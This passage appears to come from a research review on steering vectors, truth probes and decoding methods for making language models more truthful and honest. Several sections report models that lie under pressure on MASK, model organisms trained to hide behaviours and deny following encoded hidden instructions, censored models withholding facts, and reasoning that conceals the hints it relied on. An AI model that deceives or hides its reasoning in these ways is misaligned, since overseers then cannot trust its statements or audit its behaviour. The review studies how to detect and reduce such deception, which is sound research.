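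Luo and colleagues also required the vector to do better than the controls on the questions where it worked worst. It failed this requirement against all three kinds of control. The seventh-lowest of its 128 effects was −1.5, so at least seven answers moved clearly the wrong way. They don't know how sensitive this part of the test is, so the failure doesn't show that the vector is no better than the controls.

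The full test is possible to pass, since a vector that makes the model continue English text in French passed it on both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, though with a slightly different form of sign randomisation.

### Controls that resemble the vector under test

Luo and colleagues caution that many sign-randomised controls are close to the vector they are supposed to test. If every answer pair had exactly the same difference, d, the average would be a multiple of d whichever signs were drawn, so each control would be either d or −d after rescaling. About half of the controls would then be identical to the steering vector, which could not outperform them.

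Real pairs agree less than that, but a quarter of the sign-randomised controls had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the CAA vector. The four that outperformed it had similarities between 0.80 and 0.93. These four were so similar to the CAA vector that their better results are poor evidence that it lacks a specific effect.

The size of this problem can be estimated from the answer pairs alone:

A = root mean square of (dᵢ · u) / root mean square of |dᵢ|

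dᵢ is the difference for pair i, and u is the CAA vector scaled to length 1. A is near 1 if the differences mostly lie along the vector and near 0 if they are mostly at right angles to it. It was 0.61 here, and the similarities of the controls had a standard deviation of 0.58, close to that prediction. Adding more pairs doesn't automatically reduce it.

A is closely related to the agreement between pairs that Braun and colleagues found in datasets that steer well. Sign randomisation is therefore least able to test the vectors that are most likely to work.

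Because the controls vary so much in their resemblance to the CAA vector, they also show how the effect depends on direction. Luo and colleagues grouped all 960 by cosine similarity. These are some of the groups:

| Average similarity to the CAA vector | −0.88 | −0.49 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the CAA vector's effect | −80% | −17% | 29% | 73% | 85% | 91% | 97% |

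The direction clearly matters, since vectors pointing the opposite way had the opposite effect. But vectors with a cosine similarity of only 0.30 still had 73% of the effect, and would have comfortably passed a random control. Purely random vectors averaged 26% of the effect, so about a quarter of the apparent steering effect could come from any disturbance to the model. These figures come from one behaviour at one layer of one model, and Luo and colleagues did this analysis after seeing the main result.

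Raj's comparison of four models and seven behaviours, described above, had a more favourable result. CAA vectors substantially outperformed random controls, controls with shuffled labels and controls matched by KL divergence. This is consistent with the failure on Qwen3-14B, which was narrow and occurred in a model Raj didn't test.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue mathematically that no behavioural test can identify one vector as the right one, because some directions barely affect later layers and adding to a vector along them leaves the output almost unchanged. They also built two truthfulness vectors by different methods for each of two models. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.32 in one model and 0.08 in the other, yet they had similar effects on ratings of the output. This experiment is weaker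 evidence than the mathematical argument, because a general text classifier produced the ratings without checking facts, and similar ratings could also mean that neither vector did much.

### New questions and users who are right

Luo and colleagues then tested whether the effect carried over to new data. They built a set of questions from FEVER, a collection of claims checked against Wikipedia, and used 512 questions to construct vectors and 1,024 for testing.

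The improvement in the margin between right and wrong answers carried over on only one of three models, Qwen3-14B, where the margin rose by 0.37 and reversing the vector lowered it by 0.90. It did not carry over on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and on Gemma-3-27B the margin fell by 0.13. Accuracy gains did not carry over on any of the three; a margin can improve without changing which answer ranks first.

A steering vector meant to reduce sycophancy can also score well by making the model disagree with every user. Suppose a user says that pencil lead contains lead. A truth vector and a disagreement vector would both push the model towards the correct answer, graphite. If the user instead says that it contains graphite, only the disagreement vector would push the model away from the correct answer. Tests of sycophancy usually include only users who are mistaken, so both vectors can score well on them.

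Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 science facts, one with a user who is wrong and a mirrored one with a user who is right. They scored two models by the likelihood of whole answer choices and, separately, by the likelihood of continuations. In all four combinations of model and scoring method, the steering vector raised the correct answer's score when the user was wrong. In three of them, it also lowered the correct answer's score when the user was right.

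The exception was Qwen3-14B scored on answer choices, but the higher scores didn't lead to more correct answers. Accuracy fell from 79.7% to 78.1% when users were mistaken and stayed at 98.4% when they were correct. Without the mirrored prompts, all four cases would have looked like successes.

The data used to build the vector may explain the disagreement. Every answer the vector was meant to promote began with "No", and every answer it was meant to suppress began with "Yes". Namjoo and colleagues found a less extreme form of the same imbalance in TruthfulQA.

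Three people also rated short written answers to the same prompts. When users were mistaken, steering made DeepSeek-V2-Lite state the correct fact 17 percentage points more often, a net gain of 11 facts out of 64, and it did no harm when users were correct. DeepSeek-V2-Lite therefore passed the mirrored test in writing, though it had failed on both likelihood scores. Qwen3-14B gained only one fact with mistaken users. Luo and colleagues had also planned to use a judge model, but its ratings agreed too poorly with the human ratings to support any conclusions.

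*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports that making a model less likely to abandon a right answer when a user merely objects often also makes it less likely to correct a wrong one when a reference note gives real evidence. This happened with both further training and steering. Before any intervention, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned right answers after an objection 70% of the time and corrected wrong ones after seeing a note 61% of the time. The steering directions for the two behaviours partly overlap, so subtracting one tends to suppress the other. Removing the overlap before steering helped modestly, and only on some models.

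*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) gives an example in which a model steered away from sycophancy did not simply agree with an elementary mathematical truth. The model began its reply with "No" and then said it was unable to disagree.

### Hallucination detectors on new data

A single vector could improve truthfulness in general only if the model represented truth in much the same way across subjects and tasks. Detectors offer a way to check this, because a classifier that relies on a general sign of hallucination in a model's activations should also work on data it wasn't trained on.

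Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, tested hallucination detectors on RAGTruth, a set of model responses based on supplied documents. For Llama-2-7B, a leading detector, ReDeEP, had an AUC of 0.73 on the whole set, where 0.5 is chance. Its AUC was lower within each of the three tasks, at 0.64 for question answering, 0.58 for summaries and 0.40 for turning data into text.

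The overall score was higher because hallucinations are much more common in the data-to-text task. People had marked 86% of its responses as hallucinated, compared with 52% for question answering and 46% for summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues wrote a rule that flags every data-to-text response and nothing else, and it scored 0.71 without examining any answers. Data-to-text prompts have a distinctive format, which a simple probe could identify perfectly from the activations.

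Detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth scored between 0.48 and 0.55 on SQuAD, a set of reading questions. They may have failed partly because Dubanowska and colleagues used the layers that did best on the whole of RAGTruth, where recognising the task improves the score. The logistic regression they transferred scored only 0.57 on RAGTruth's question-answering task, compared with 0.69 at a better layer. A layer chosen for its score within a single task might have transferred better.

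Newer results are mixed:

- *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) trained classifiers on small sets of neurons that seem to be linked to hallucination. They had an average AUC of 0.78 within a subject area and 0.56 across areas.
- *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) found that similar classifiers did better than chance in all six transfers between three question-answering datasets. For two of the datasets, the selected neurons didn't overlap at all, so the signal doesn't seem to belong to a fixed set of neurons.
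- *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports the strongest transfer. Probes trained on RAGTruth scored between 0.84 and 0.94 on question answering from HaluEval, another hallucination benchmark.

The last result supports detection more than steering. Those probes read the activations of a separate observer model as it processes the text, so they can learn to detect a mismatch between an answer and a document even if the model that wrote the answer doesn't represent its own error.

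### Truth directions under rewording

A statement's wording can affect how well probes separate true from false as much as its subject does. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements with typos, unusual word order and translation into French or Spanish. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separated the simplest original statements almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.96. Across ten models, the separation got worse as the text became less like ordinary writing.

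Haller and colleagues still found the decline after retraining the probes on the altered statements, so old probes failing on new text can't fully explain it. The model's own activations separated true from false statements less clearly, which leaves a steering vector less of a distinction to use.

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports a bigger drop from ordinary paraphrases. A direction learned from TruthfulQA had a nearly perfect AUC on the original wording but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrased questions. However, the models were fine-tuned on incorrect answers, so the direction may partly reflect that training, and the result may apply less to normal models.

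Some failures depend on which layer the probe reads. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Probes from layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got the negated statements almost exactly backwards, with an AUC near 0, because they had learned a mixture of truth and grammar. Probes from the middle layers handled both forms well. Transfer was much poorer for statements that require counting or arithmetic. Poulis and colleagues report that *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also found strong transfer across simple logical changes, but weaker transfer to question sets such as MMLU and TriviaQA.

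Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, offer a way to reconcile these results by proposing that models have some directions that track truth in general and others that track it in only one area. On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes transferred well between five kinds of truth, including facts about the world, logic and fiction, but were close to chance, at about 0.55, on sycophantic lies, where the model drops its own answer to match a user who claims expertise. A probe trained on all the areas together worked on all of them, so a general direction exists.

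The general direction did not work for steering. Ying and colleagues added their directions to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and measured its preference for the right answer on 1,024 factual questions. Most area-specific directions helped, raising the log-ratio of right to wrong answers by 0.05 on average. The general direction lowered it by 0.07. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which this test doesn't involve.

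Even the helpful directions had tiny effects, since a shift of 0.05 multiplies the odds of the right answer by only 1.05. The effect was smallest where the model had preferred the wrong answer. Steering mostly made the model more confident when it was already right, where there is little to gain.

The meaning of a direction can also change during a conversation. According to *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), a model can represent a statement as factual at the start and as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. Steering along the same direction had very different effects at different points in the conversation. Most benchmarks use single-turn questions, so they wouldn't detect this.

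### Behaviour that should stay the same

A vector may act on the right property and still damage others. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide this problem into three tests of specificity:

- **General specificity:** the model keeps its fluency and its scores on unrelated tasks, such as MMLU.
- **Control specificity:** closely related behaviour that was already right stays right.
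- **Robust specificity:** that related behaviour also survives misleading or hostile inputs.

One paper reviewed twelve earlier papers on steering, including those on ITI and CAA. Most of them checked fluency or benchmark scores, but none tested robust specificity.

Goyal and Daumé applied all three tests to steering against unfaithful answers, meaning answers that ignore a supplied document. One of their questions is who won the American college basketball championship in 1994. Arkansas won, but the document has been edited to name Duke. Steering is meant to make the model give the faithful answer, "Duke".

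The model should still answer "Arkansas" when it is given no document or a distractor, such as a sentence about Kentucky winning in 1996. The table gives the percentage of desired answers before and after steering with a difference-of-means vector, the kind used in ITI and CAA.

| Model | Edited document | No document | Distractor | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35 → 52 | 49 → 48 | 46 → 25 | 55 → 62 |
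| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 55 → 80 | 42 → 40 | 25 → 4 | 62 → 60 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 52 → 62 | 32 → 27 | 22 → 4 | 49 → 44 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 55 → 69 | 18 → 20 | 14 → 1 | 29 → 24 |

The vector made every model more faithful and mostly preserved its answers when there was no document. With a distractor, it removed most of the right answers on three of the four models. The other four steering methods also lost right answers with distractors, and the loss across all methods and models was 10 to 25 points. The vectors seem to make a model take its answer from the document whether or not the document contains one.

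Whether such a vector is worth using depends on how often the documents answer the question. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it gains 25 points when the document answers the question and loses 21 when it doesn't, so the two roughly cancel if both cases are equally common. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it gains 10 and loses 18, so documents that answer the question would have to be nearly twice as common as those that don't for the vector to break even. A search system that often retrieves loosely related text could easily fall below that ratio.

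Goyal and Daumé had tried to prevent side effects by including questions without documents in the data used to build the vectors. They didn't include distractors. Doing so might have helped, but they doubt that adding examples of known problems would protect against new ones. In their other experiment, vectors meant to reduce needless refusals similarly left safety behaviour mostly intact on ordinary requests but weakened it under adversarial prompts.

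The study of context grounding mentioned earlier found few side effects from a similar vector. At moderate strength, the vector helped on 10% of inputs and hurt on none. MMLU accuracy fell from 42.3% to 40.0%, which is within sampling error, and answers from memory hardly changed. These checks resemble Goyal and Daumé's tests of general and control specificity, which their own vectors mostly passed.

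Steering can also affect behaviour unrelated to facts. *SteeringSafety* (2025) found that successful steering against hallucination usually had little effect on other behaviour, but one form caused large changes in measures of implicit bias and political views on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) searches more broadly by applying each vector at increasing strengths and recording how quickly each of 67 behaviours changes. This could reveal side effects that nobody thought to test for.

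Steering settings that pass a check on one set of questions may fail on another. Raj chose steering strengths that kept benchmark losses within a set limit, then repeated the measurements on fresh questions. With a 1-point limit, only 37.5% of the chosen settings still improved the target behaviour and stayed within the limit, compared with 72.7% for a 3-point limit. Each benchmark had at most 1,500 fresh questions, too few to reliably confirm a loss below 1 point, so some of the settings that failed may have been harmless.

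## Steering models that withhold what they know

A steering vector can't supply a fact that the model never learned. Tests of honesty avoid this problem, because the model gives the true answer in one setting and a false one in another. Suppose a model answers "graphite" when a user asks what pencil lead contains, but writes "real lead" when a company asks for advertising copy. An intervention only has to make the second answer match the first. This should be easier than correcting a misconception, though an honest model will still repeat anything it has learned wrongly.

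### Establishing what a model believes

The honesty benchmark MASK treats a model's consistent neutral answers as its beliefs. People wrote the prompts that pressure it to lie, and the score is:

honesty = 1 − share of examples on which the model lies

The score is the percentage of examples on which a model doesn't lie, so it includes evasive answers and cases where the model has no consistent belief. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6% of the examples and so scored 73.4%, but Ren and colleagues found no model that was explicitly honest on more than 46%. An intervention can therefore raise the score by making a model more evasive, much as extra refusals can raise a truth score on TruthfulQA.

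The labels seem fairly sound. The automated pipeline agreed with manual labels on 86.4% of 150 examples. When Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had told the truth, its answers matched the labels 83.6% of the time.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Qwen3 models, which censor political topics. The models often give false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests but sometimes answer correctly. The researchers showed Qwen3-32B its own answers as if another model had written them and asked it to pick out the false ones. Its accuracy, averaged over true and false answers, was 86%, compared with 92% for the uncensored GPT-4.1 mini. Qwen3-32B evidently has much of the relevant knowledge, although some of its errors could still come from ignorance.

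A third approach is to train a model to lie, so that researchers know in advance what it is hiding. Such models are called model organisms. But a model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still represents the sky as blue, a point that *Did you lie* credits to Smith, Chughtai and their co-authors (2025). The training may instead have changed the model's belief, or taught it to produce the sentence as a reflex.

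In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving surveyed seven families of models trained to lie. For most families, they found only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs their lies were supposed to contradict. The models' creators had usually checked only that the models made the false statements. Cooney and colleagues built 13 replacement models and used each one's written reasoning to check whether it held the hidden belief.

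Lies are hard to label even when a model has had no special training. Anthropic describes a collection of about 200,000 examples from eight model families, in which a review changed about a quarter of the labels. Many apparent lies may be confusion instead.

### Representation engineering on MASK

Ren and colleagues tested two ways of making Llama 2 models more honest. One was a system prompt asking for honest and truthful answers. The other, LoRRA, comes from representation engineering, a family of methods that read or change a model's internal activations.

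LoRRA runs each training input with an honest and a dishonest instruction, and uses the difference between the activations to set a target:

target = h + α(h with the honest instruction − h with the dishonest one)

LoRRA then trains adapters, small additions to the weights of earlier layers, until the activations in later layers are close to the target. This trains the effect of a steering vector into the model, so LoRRA isn't strictly an inference-time intervention.

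| Model | Gain from the honesty prompt | Gain from LoRRA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | +12.2 | +6.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | +8.8 | +13.1 |

The prompt did better on the smaller model and LoRRA on the larger one. Both gains are in the honesty score, so some of the improvement could be evasion. Ren and colleagues conclude that neither method is enough to prevent lying.

### Honesty steering of Llama-3.3-70B

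In July 2026, another group reported larger gains with ordinary steering, which doesn't change the model's weights. They gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 50 user prompts, each once with an honest system prompt and once with a malicious one, and averaged the activations over each response. They then trained a logistic regression to separate the two sets, and used it to get both the steering direction and a boundary between honest and dishonest activations.

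They used the direction in three ways:

- Uniform steering adds the same vector at every token, like CAA.
- Target steering changes only tokens on the dishonest side of the boundary, and moves them all to one fixed position on the honest side.
- Mirror steering also changes only those tokens, but moves each one further the deeper it was on the dishonest side.

In an invented example, the boundary is at 0 and honest activations lie above it. Target steering with a target of 2 moves tokens at −3 and −0.1 both to 2, while a full mirror reflection moves them to 3 and 0.1. The difference matters for tokens just below the boundary, because target steering changes them a lot when they needed little or no change.

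The group tried every layer and a range of strengths, and kept only settings that retained at least 90% of the model's usual coherence score. The best layer was around layer 26 of 80. They then tested the direction on MASK and on Among Us, a game in which impostors have to deceive the other players, called crewmates. They steered only the impostors, so honest play should help the crewmates win.

The last column below shows how often a judge preferred the steered model's answers to ordinary requests over the unsteered model's. An intervention with no effect on quality would score 50%.

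| Steering on Llama-3.3-70B | MASK honesty | Crewmates' win rate | Preferred on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 49% | 50% |
| Uniform | 77.1% | not reported | about 9% |
| Target | 81.2% | 95% | about 9% |
| Mirror | 75.5% | 80% | about 42% |

All three methods raised the MASK score by more than 20 points, but uniform and target steering severely reduced the quality of ordinary answers. The group explains that many activations from harmless requests fall close to the boundary or just below it, so target steering shifts them too.

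This damage weakens the most impressive result in the table. The group left uniform steering out of the Among Us test so that poor play wouldn't be mistaken for honesty, but target steering did just as badly on ordinary requests, and impostors who can't play well will lose even if they aren't honest. The 80% win rate under mirror steering is better evidence because that method did much less damage.

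Two further tests applied the same direction to models that had since received more training:

- **Hidden behaviours.** AuditBench is a collection of models trained to carry a behaviour they won't admit to. An AI investigator found the behaviour in 42 to 44% of cases without steering and 83 to 91% with the new vector as a tool. The honesty vector that came with the benchmark gave 35 to 39%, worse than no steering.
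- **A model trained on risky financial advice.** This training had made the model misbehave more broadly and lowered its MASK score from 56.3% to 46.2%. Target steering raised the score to 79.4% and mirror steering to 74.6%. Misaligned answers fell from 40.7% to 24.2% and 20.8%.

The AuditBench result is encouraging because the investigator has to identify the planted behaviour, which a vague confession wouldn't reveal. But some damage that is acceptable in an audit would be unacceptable in a deployed system. The group estimates only about a 40% chance that the method could run permanently without fresh calibration for each deployment.

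### Steering compared with honesty prompts and fine-tuning

In November 2025, Anthropic published a broader comparison using models that made statements they supposedly believed to be false. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary of the study, reports that fine-tuning on general examples of honesty raised honesty from 27% to 65% across five settings. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025* also ranks fine-tuning first.

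Steering reduced dishonesty much less than fine-tuning, which cut it by about half, from 73% to 35%. The write-up of the Llama-3.3-70B tests gives Anthropic's steering result as a cut of about 15%, compared with about 60% on MASK in its own tests. If the 15% is relative to the same 73% starting point, steering would have raised honesty from 27% to about 38%.

However, the fine-tuning result may be too high. Basani, Tan and Li (2026), in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, examined one kind of model trained to lie that Anthropic had used. They trained Llama-3.3-70B to obey hidden instructions in a user's message, such as an encoded request to reply in Polish, and to deny doing so afterwards. It obeyed 81% of the time and almost never admitted it.

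Fine-tuning the model on Anthropic's honesty data then raised its confession rate from 0.6% to about 90%. But the fine-tuned model obeyed the hidden instruction only about 13% of the time, so most of its confessions were to something it no longer did. It also confessed on 52% of prompts that contained no hidden instruction.

After fine-tuning on 500 examples of ordinary chat, which had nothing to do with honesty, the model obeyed only about 8% of the hidden instructions. Basani and colleagues point out that Anthropic didn't report whether its models still followed their hidden instructions after fine-tuning, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the models no longer following them. This was one of several settings, and the problem may be smaller in the others.

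Steering should be a fairer test of models that withhold what they know, because it leaves the trained behaviour in the weights. But in a brief trial by Basani and colleagues, steering produced no genuine confessions, and it produced false ones at rates of up to 12% on prompts without a hidden instruction.

Testing on censored models avoids part of this problem, because their developers trained them to withhold information for reasons unrelated to any experiment. Casademunt and colleagues wrote 90 test questions on 12 sensitive topics and assembled more than 1,500 facts that good answers could mention. They compared steering to a system prompt for truthfulness and to fine-tuning on honesty data that didn't cover the sensitive topics.

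Their honesty score measures how accurate and complete an answer is from 0 to 100, so unlike the MASK score it penalises evasion. The second number in each cell below is the percentage of answers that contradicted at least one of the facts.

| Method | Qwen3-32B: score / answers with a falsehood | Qwen3-VL-8B: score / answers with a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 / 36.6% | 17.2 / 45.4% |
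| Steering | 59.5 / 24.8% | 25.9 / 46.4% |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 52.0 / 32.9% | 40.2 / 37.0% |
| Honesty prompt | 52.3 / 35.2% | 19.8 / 36.2% |

On Qwen3-32B, steering gave the best result of the three on both measures. It also did best when Casademunt and colleagues pooled ten answers to each question. With steering, the model got 85% of the facts right, compared with 77% after fine-tuning, 76% with the prompt and 69% with no intervention.

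The steering vector came from 306 pairs in which the model made the same statement, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate. The pairs had nothing to do with China, so the vector couldn't have supplied the missing facts. Adding random noise to the activations had little effect, which suggests that the gain didn't come just from disturbing the model. A vector for a related property, such as willingness to discuss sensitive subjects, would be a stronger control than noise.

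The order changed on the smaller model. Steering raised the honesty score by 9 points but didn't reduce falsehoods. It mostly made the model answer more often, with refusals falling from 18% to 10%. The prompt reduced falsehoods but nearly doubled refusals, to 35%. Fine-tuning improved every measure, adding 23 points to the honesty score.

Some of that fine-tuning gain may come from weakening the censorship rather than teaching honesty. Casademunt and colleagues found that training on ordinary chat data also made answers more truthful, though less than honesty data did. The difference hardly matters to someone who only wants the facts, but it does to anyone who expects the fine-tuned model to be honest about other things.

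### Steering models to admit using hints

A model can also withhold the reason for its answer. Developers hope to detect bad behaviour by reading what reasoning models write before answering, but this works only if the reasoning mentions what influenced the answer. Researchers call such reasoning faithful, a term also used for output that matches a source document or image.

In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions with added hints towards a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. They built steering vectors from reasoning that did and didn't mention the hint, then measured how often steering made the model acknowledge the hint.

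The vectors worked reliably on only one of three models, Gemma-3 12B. With the Stanford hint, that model's acknowledgment rose by 26 points on MMLU, 10 on BBH (difficult reasoning tasks), and 6 on GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The average changes on Gemma-3 4B and Qwen-3.5 9B were close to zero.

On GPQA, steering made 22% of the responses start mentioning the hint and 16% stop mentioning it, so the net gain was small. Reporting only the 22% would make the vector look far better than it was.

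The model might also have mentioned the hint more often because steering drew its attention to the hint and made it rely on the hint more. But on MMLU, the share of Gemma-3 12B's answers that matched the hint rose only from 32% to 35%, while the share of those answers whose reasoning didn't mention the hint fell from 31% to 5%. This is good evidence that steering led the model to state something it would otherwise have left out, though accuracy on the same questions fell by 7 points.

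A vector's effect depended far more on the hint or dataset Nguyen and colleagues tested it on than on the one they built it from. When they applied a vector to a different hint or dataset, its effect correlated strongly with that of the vector built for that hint or dataset (0.87 across hints and 0.97 across datasets), but only weakly with its effect in its original setting (0.11 and 0.22). Vectors built from datasets where steering had no effect on Qwen-3.5 9B still worked on GPQA.

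Using the same questions for both measurements inflated the strong correlations. When Nguyen and colleagues used separate halves of the questions, the correlations fell to 0.41 and 0.75, partly because smaller samples are noisier. A developer therefore can't judge a vector by its results on the data that produced it, and a vector that does poorly in one setting may still do well in another.

One model judge supplied all the labels, and nobody checked them against human labels. Mentioning a hint also doesn't prove that the reasoning is faithful, since a steered model may cite a hint that didn't influence its answer.

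### Why the results differ

The interventions mostly worked better on larger models. LoRRA gained more on the 13B model than on the 7B one, steering gained more on Qwen3-32B than on Qwen3-VL-8B, and the hint vectors worked only on the largest of three models. Larger models may contain more knowledge that steering can bring out, or may represent honesty more clearly. But these comparisons don't isolate the effect of size, because the models also differ in other ways. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, accepts images as input, and its reasoning can't be switched off.

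The way researchers build the vector matters in some studies and not in others. On AuditBench, two honesty vectors gave opposite results on the same models. Glover argues in *Caught and Corrected* that construction is crucial, and reports that a vector built from a model's uninstructed deception can override an explicit instruction to keep lying. But Nguyen and colleagues got similar results from four construction methods, including one that used invented reasoning. All four targeted the same behaviour, mentioning hints, so the choice of examples may matter more than the arithmetic that turns them into a vector. The successful Llama-3.3-70B vector used a classifier's weights, although that type of direction did worse than a difference of means in ITI.

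Differences in tuning could explain some of the rest. The Llama-3.3-70B group searched every layer and found the best results about a third of the way up. Casademunt and colleagues tried only two depths, halfway and three quarters of the way up, and two steering strengths, using ten development questions. A wider search might have improved their steering results, although the best layer for a different Qwen model in the July 2026 work was halfway up. Nguyen and colleagues used probes to choose layers, but the probes had badly overfitted their training data.

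How well steering works probably also depends on the kind of lie. On MASK, the prompt gives the model a reason to lie. The Llama-3.3-70B vector came from a contrast between honest and malicious prompts, which closely matches that setup, so part of the gain may come from getting the model to disregard a bad instruction. That would help less when training has built the concealment into the weights, as with the hidden encoded instructions, although the AuditBench results show that steering can still work there. MASK also excludes lies of omission. A sales assistant that didn't mention a product's defect would pass, and a vector that turned false statements into silence would raise a model's score.

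## Retesting several methods together on instruction-tuned models

Papers that test different methods often use different models, prompts and judges, so their results are hard to compare. In June 2026, Sun compared 15 methods under shared conditions. Four of the five models were instruction-tuned, and most already did well without intervention. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave true and informative answers to 61% of the TruthfulQA questions, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 76%. ITI's largest gain had come on a model that started at 32.5%.

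The methods included ITI, DoLa, contrastive decoding, learned adapters, and prompts that make a model reason or check its work. Sun tested them on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and the question-answering part of HaluEval, with six controls:

- Methods that need training learn from 512 HaluEval examples, so they see no TruthfulQA questions.
- Two judge models mark the answers, and Sun also varies the marking prompt.
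- Each method has to beat simple sampling settings, such as a low temperature.
- Separate scores cover answers of similar length and answers that aren't refusals.
- Resampling the questions 10,000 times gives a confidence interval for each gain.
- Runs with three random seeds show how much scores vary by chance, which was about 1.3 points either way.

### One adapter under different conditions

Sun's main example is TRACE-LD, a small network that learns to adjust a model's logits as it writes. These are its gains and losses on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, measured by the share of answers that are both true and informative:

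| Conditions | Change from greedy decoding |
|---|---|
| Trained on data that overlaps with 27% of TruthfulQA | +7.5 |
| Trained on HaluEval, tested on 100 questions | +1.0 |
| As above, answers of similar length only | +0.5 |
| As above, refusals excluded | −2.2 |
| As above, Llama judge with a detailed rubric | −3.0 |
| As above, Qwen judge | −21.0 |
| Trained on HaluEval, tested on all 817 questions | −2.0 |

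The score fell 9.5 points from the best result to the full-benchmark result, and changing the training data accounted for 6.5 of them. It fell the other 3 points when Sun tested on 817 questions instead of 100, and a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

TRACE-LD may simply be a poor method. It changed 15% of the tokens it was applied to, and more than half of those were function words such as "the". The gate meant to switch it on when there is a risk of error was almost always fully open. It lowered Llama's score by 5.8 points even on HaluEval, the source of its training data. Its fall from +7.5 to −2.0 shows how much a measured gain can depend on the test, but it is not direct evidence about ITI or DoLa.

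### Wins, losses and sample size

The full-benchmark result is easy to check by hand. Compared with greedy decoding, the adapter turned 72 failures into passes ("wins") and 88 passes into failures ("losses"). The other 657 questions got the same verdict both times and don't affect the difference. With W wins, L losses and N questions:

difference = (W − L)/N = (72 − 88)/817 = −2.0 points

standard error = √(W + L − (W − L)²/N)/N = √159.7/817 = 1.5 points

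The 95% range, about two standard errors either way, is −5.0 to +1.1. Sun's resampling gives almost the same range. The adapter could therefore be slightly helpful or moderately harmful.

| Method, all 817 questions | Wins | Losses | Change | Sun's 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature of 0.3 | 61 | 53 | +1.0 | −1.6 to +3.5 |
| TRACE-LD | 72 | 88 | −2.0 | −4.9 to +1.1 |
| Self-critique | 68 | 43 | +3.1 | +0.5 to +5.6 |

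The temperature result is a useful reference point because a little randomness in sampling gives a model no new facts, yet it changed the verdict on 114 questions. Sun points out that the gain from sampling matched or beat those of the learned adapters, but all of these differences seem too small to interpret.

Self-critique, in which the model reviews its answer and writes a new one, is the only method here whose range excludes zero. Its p-value is 0.021, but this rises to 0.063 when multiplied by three to account for Sun's three comparisons, so even this result is borderline.

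Most of Sun's comparisons used only 100 or 200 questions. If a method changes the verdict on about 20% of questions, as the adapter did, the precision at each sample size is roughly:

| Questions | Standard error | 95% margin | Effect that a test would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.4 points | ±8.7 | 12 points |
| 200 | 3.1 points | ±6.1 | 9 points |
| 817 | 1.5 points | ±3.0 | 4 points |

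Sun gives the smallest detectable effect as 4.8 points, once when discussing the full benchmark and once for 200 questions. That figure is about right for the full benchmark but much too low for 200 questions.

### Training on the test questions

Sun attributes most of the adapter's +7.5 to contamination, meaning that it had trained on some of the questions in the test. But a second experiment, which varied the amount of overlap, found the opposite:

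| Training data | Overlap with the test | Change |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, 512 examples | 0% | +1.5 |
| Similar questions, 100 examples | 0% | +1.0 |
| TruthfulQA, 40 examples | 5% | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA, 220 examples | 27% | −1.5 |

The same overlap of about 27% thus produced a gain of 7.5 points in one experiment and a loss of 1.5 in the other. Sun takes the downward trend as a sign of memorisation, but memorising answers should raise the score on those questions. The trend could be noise, since it spans only 3 points and the scores are all multiples of half a point, which suggests a test of 200 questions. Separate scores for the overlapping and new questions would have shown whether memorisation was responsible, but Sun reports only combined scores.

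There is clearer evidence that fitting a method to TruthfulQA inflates its apparent value. *Think More, Hallucinate Less* (2025) compared several methods on two instruction-tuned models, using a version of ITI fitted to TruthfulQA. GPT-4 marked the written answers against the correct ones:

| Model | Method | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Unmodified | 24.5 | 35.6 | 3.0 |
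| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | ITI | 37.5 | 35.2 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Unmodified | 26.5 | 34.0 | 5.5 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | ITI | 17.0 | 32.2 | 3.0 |

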